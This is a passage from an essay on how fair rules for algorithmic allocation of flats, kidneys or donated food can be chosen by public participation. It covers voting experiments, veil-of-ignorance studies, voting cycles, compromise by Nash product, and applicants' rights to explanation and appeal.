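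The learned rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against shares in proportion to the number of coins each player contributed, and 54.5% against shares in proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player contributed. It also won 63.3% against human referees, who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote they attracted. The learned rule resembled the fraction-based rule, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. When the players' starting amounts were most unequal, it did no better than the fraction-based rule, winning 47.4% of the votes.

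Three poorer players can outvote one richer player, so a majority might vote itself the larger share. The researchers also trained a rule on virtual players who maximised their own earnings, and it paid out mainly to the three poorer players when players started with unequal amounts. Real players preferred the original rule, by 57.2% to 42.8%. Under the rule trained on virtual players, the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone.

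The richer player was safe because he had something to withhold, but people who need help often have nothing to withhold. Suppose ten residents vote on how to divide 60 hours of home help. Equal shares would give each of them 6 hours, but six could vote to take 10 hours each and leave the other four with none. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest changing what the system maximises to protect minorities, much as the law does. Someone other than the majority would then have to choose those protections. The researchers present their method as a way to develop policies, and would let elected representatives decide whether to adopt them.

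### Choosing without knowing one's place

Under Rawls's veil of ignorance, people choose rules without knowing their own position in society, so members of a majority can't knowingly vote to enrich themselves. Weidinger and colleagues tested this idea in five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees from fields of different quality, with an AI assistant to help. The participant chose whether the assistant would help the players in the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in the best fields. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

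In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their field were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst off. In the second study, which had 890 participants, not knowing multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6. For example, if half of the people who knew their field had made this choice, about 72% of those who didn't know would have made it.

The researchers then gave people a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known it. People who had chosen to maximise the harvest mostly switched when they stood to lose by it, whether or not they had known their field.

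Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about whether someone behind the veil should gamble. These participants seem to have thought more about fairness than about risk. In the first study, whether they mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices, and their attitude to risk for about 6.5%. However, they explained their choices afterwards, so some may have been justifying a choice made for other reasons.

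The wording also mattered. In four studies, the options were worded "Collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged" or "Collect as many trees as possible". In the fifth, people saw charts of the results labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and whether they knew their field no longer had a statistically significant effect on their choice. With 235 participants, that study could have missed a moderate effect. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words to reason morally about a principle. They may be right, but the word "disadvantaged" also evokes sympathy, and "as many trees as possible" doesn't. A city that used this method should try several accurate descriptions of each rule and be wary of the result if the winner changes.

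A choice behind the veil is good evidence of what people think is fair when they can't favour their own interests. But it doesn't by itself give a rule authority, because the applicants for the flat never agreed to let a few hundred strangers decide for them. The experiment also offered only two principles, leaving out compromises such as guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximising the total, which some earlier experiments found people prefer.

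### Asking the public, and asking those involved

After a principle is chosen, someone still has to set its weights. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) took weights from the public in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie, and the researchers used the public's weights only to choose among them.

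They first asked 100 people which facts about patients such a policy should consider. Another 289 people then compared imaginary patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and whether they had skin cancer in remission. Participants chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no skin cancer in 94% of the comparisons that included that patient. They chose the opposite patient, a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission, in only 6.4%.

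Breaking ties with the weights had a large effect on which patients found a match. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the weights, but with them, patients of the most popular type found one nearly twice as often as those of the least popular type. Almost all of the change affected patients whose blood types made them hard to match. A different set of weights that ranked the patients in the same order gave much the same results.

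Survey answers are a shaky basis for such a difference. Eighty people said the policy should consider age, but the question had used age as its example. Freedman and colleagues also suspect that more people would have named a criminal record if the survey had asked about it directly. The people who compared patients were 37 on average and none was over 70, so they were mostly judging a risk of old age that they didn't yet face. Some of their answers may also have expressed disapproval of drinkers, which would be uncomfortably close to the Seattle committee's judgments of social worth. The researchers don't recommend using these weights in a real exchange, and would want medical advice and input from patients, donors and hospital staff.

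For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with the people involved in 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Sending food where the need was greater would mean longer drives for volunteers.

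Over a year, 23 participants from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations helped design an algorithm. Each compared pairs of possible deliveries, and a program learned a model of that person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and then chose whichever model represented them better. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings using the Borda rule, an old voting method. With ten recipients, a model gives 9 points to its first choice, 8 to its second and so on down to 0, and the algorithm recommends the recipients with the most points. In tests on past donations, the algorithm spread food more equitably than the staff had, without making deliveries less efficient.

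But the people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally didn't know how the food reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers attribute this to relying on volunteers, and planned to recruit more widely. Only 15 participants finished every session. For a housing algorithm, the equivalent would be to consult landlords, caseworkers and shelter managers but nobody who had been homeless. A city could do better by paying applicants and former applicants for their time and meeting them where they already go for help.

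Since 2025, several writers on participation have looked beyond one-off consultation. Elmqvist (2025), in *Participatory AI*, draws on a Scandinavian movement of the 1970s in which workers helped design the machines they would use. He wants people to treat AI models less as a company's product and more as something they share. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that consulting people repeatedly without acting on what they say can wear them out, and suggests combining local control with common standards. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026), in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, draw lessons from Detroit's food sovereignty movement. They find that control over new technology is usually top-down and reactive, so marginalised communities have little power until after the harm is done.

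*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), written by several of the researchers behind the voting experiment, reviews the use of AI to design auctions, taxes and redistribution. One system it describes set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. The designers chose that formula, so the system was working out how to achieve a trade-off they had already made. The allocator that learned to forgive free riders had a similar limit, because its designers had told it to maximise players' total earnings rather than their votes.

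### When majorities go round in a circle

Even if everyone affected can vote, there may be no rule that a majority prefers to each of the others. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three ways to allocate flats.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in crisis | Need | Benefit | Waiting time |
| Young workers | Benefit | Waiting time | Need |
| Long-term applicants | Waiting time | Need | Benefit |

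Families in crisis and long-term applicants both prefer need to benefit, so need wins that vote by two groups to one. Benefit beats waiting time with the votes of families in crisis and young workers, and waiting time beats need with the votes of young workers and long-term applicants. Each rule loses to another, although every group's ranking is consistent. The Borda rule doesn't pick a winner either, because it gives each option 3 points.

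Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the result, because the rule left out of the first vote always wins. If the council first votes between need and benefit, need wins but then loses to waiting time. If it starts with benefit and waiting time, need wins in the end.

People can also gain by voting insincerely. When the first vote is between need and benefit, the families in crisis end up with waiting time, their last choice, if they vote sincerely. If they vote for benefit in the first round instead, benefit beats need and then waiting time, so they get their second choice. Tacchetti and colleagues note that every voting system based on rankings either allows such tactics or has some other serious defect, such as a dictator or a cycle.

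The rule in the redistribution game won more votes overall than each of its three simple rivals, so it couldn't be part of a cycle with them, though an untested rule might still have beaten it. When there is a cycle, the council can't honestly claim that the winner is what the public wants. It can say that it followed a voting procedure it had announced in advance, which is a good reason to publish the order of the votes before anyone knows who would gain from it.

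### Finding a compromise

Majority votes also ignore how much a rule matters to each group. A council could instead ask each group to score every proposal, then choose the one with the highest sum of scores or the highest product (the Nash product). Suppose three equally large groups score three proposals.

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 101 | 1 | 203 | 10,201 |
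| Second | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |
| Third | 1 | 51 | 101 | 153 | 5,151 |

The first proposal, which gives two groups nearly everything and the third almost nothing, has the higher sum, while the second, which gives all three a moderate result, has the higher product.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people in the United States to pick the best compromise among proposals that might, for example, cut waiting times or the cost of a medical visit for three groups. When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, 116 of 216 answers matched the product, 37 matched the sum, and the rest were for the remaining proposal. When participants also saw charts, between 145 and 165 answers matched the product, even with a chart designed to make the sum easy to see.

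The participants also preferred the product to maximin. But people who saw only numbers often seemed confused. When the sum and the product agreed on the best proposal, only 56 of 132 answers chose it, compared with the 44 expected by chance. The question may also have favoured the product, because the word "compromise" suggests something every group can accept. People asked for the "best policy" might have favoured the sum more.

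Each method has a weakness. Under the sum, a small group with very strong views can outweigh everyone else, and a group that multiplies all its scores by ten gets ten times the influence. Inflating scores this way doesn't change the result under the product, just as doubling Ana's numbers didn't, but a group can still defeat a proposal by giving it a very low score. If group 1 lowered its score for the second proposal from 51 to 1, that proposal's product would fall to 2,601 and the first proposal would win.

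The product also protects small groups less than it seems to. When groups differ in size, Moore and colleagues raise each group's score to the power of its share of the population. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a fall in its score from 101 to 1 lowers the product by only about 4.5%. Raising everyone else's score from 51 to 54 would more than make up for that. A council that wants to guarantee a small minority a minimum therefore has to do so separately.

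These scores represent how much each group gains, but moral views are harder to score. If someone thinks it is unjust to rank patients by age, her objection can't be treated as a loss of 50 points that a shorter wait would make up. She may still accept a compromise that gives her view some weight, such as considering age only when two patients are otherwise equal. People reach such compromises by discussing their reasons, and a formula applied to their initial scores is unlikely to produce one.

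### What people are owed afterwards

Even after choosing a rule properly, the city still has obligations to the people it ranks. Daniels and Sabin proposed that insurers publish their reasons for limiting care, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and allow appeals and revisions, with some way to enforce these requirements. The city owes the forty applicants much the same.

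Applicants should first be told that software will rank them, what it is meant to measure and which records it uses. They need to know this before the decision so that anyone whose file omits a hospital stay or a violent partner can add that information.

Applicants should also get reasons they can understand. The city could tell someone that overcrowding gave her 20 points and waiting time 15, and that the successful applicant had 10 more for a medical condition. She could check this and see what to dispute. A list of 300 variables would be accurate but useless to her, and so would a statement that the algorithm had assessed her application. In the food project, staff could see each recipient's total points, how each group of participants had ranked it on average, and what made it stand out. Even a learned rule can be simple enough to explain. The one in the redistribution game ignored past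 rounds, so a single chart could show how it turned the players' contributions into shares. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that more powerful systems are often harder to understand, which is a reason to use one only if it does much better.

An applicant who thinks the city got something wrong should be able to appeal to a person with the power to change the result. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must give people a hearing before cutting off their welfare payments. That case protected people already receiving help, and applicants may have weaker rights. European data protection law lets people contest many fully automated decisions that seriously affect them and ask for a person to intervene. The reviewer needs time and evidence, because one who sees only the score will probably approve it. If the appeal succeeds after someone else has moved into the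 flat, the city should offer the applicant the next suitable one, since the new tenant did nothing wrong.

An appeal corrects mistakes in applying the rule. If an applicant complains that the rule gives too little weight to children's schooling, the reviewer shouldn't invent a new weight for her, because the other thirty-nine applicants would still be judged by the old one. Her complaint should go to whoever set the weights. The city should fix a date for reviewing the weights, publish who got flats and who didn't, and say what it changed in response to complaints. People have more reason to take part again if they can see that an earlier complaint made a difference.

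### The objection that published rules invite gaming

A housing manager might object that applicants will exploit any rule the city publishes. If a night in a shelter earns 10 points, some families who could stay with relatives will go to a shelter, and others will falsely claim they did. Honest applicants will then lose flats to people who studied the rule.

This is a serious objection, but secrecy doesn't keep the rule from everyone. Caseworkers, advisers and people with well-connected friends will learn how it works, and applicants with capable AI agents may be able to infer it from past decisions. The people who don't learn it will mostly be those with the least help. Secrecy also hides the city's own mistakes, including a label that measures the wrong thing.

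Some of the behaviour the manager fears isn't cheating either. A family that sees a doctor because the rule counts medical evidence may just be documenting a need it already had. The city can deal with false claims by checking records and penalising fraud. The family that moves into a shelter for the points isn't lying, but it is making its children's lives worse to qualify, and the fault is in the rule. The city could remove the reason to move by giving the same points to families who have no secure home and are sleeping on a relative's floor.

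Checking such claims costs money, and some false ones will still succeed. The city can reduce how many do by keeping secret which files it will audit and how it detects forged documents. Applicants need to know the criteria and weights to understand or appeal a decision, but they don't need to know which claims the city will check.
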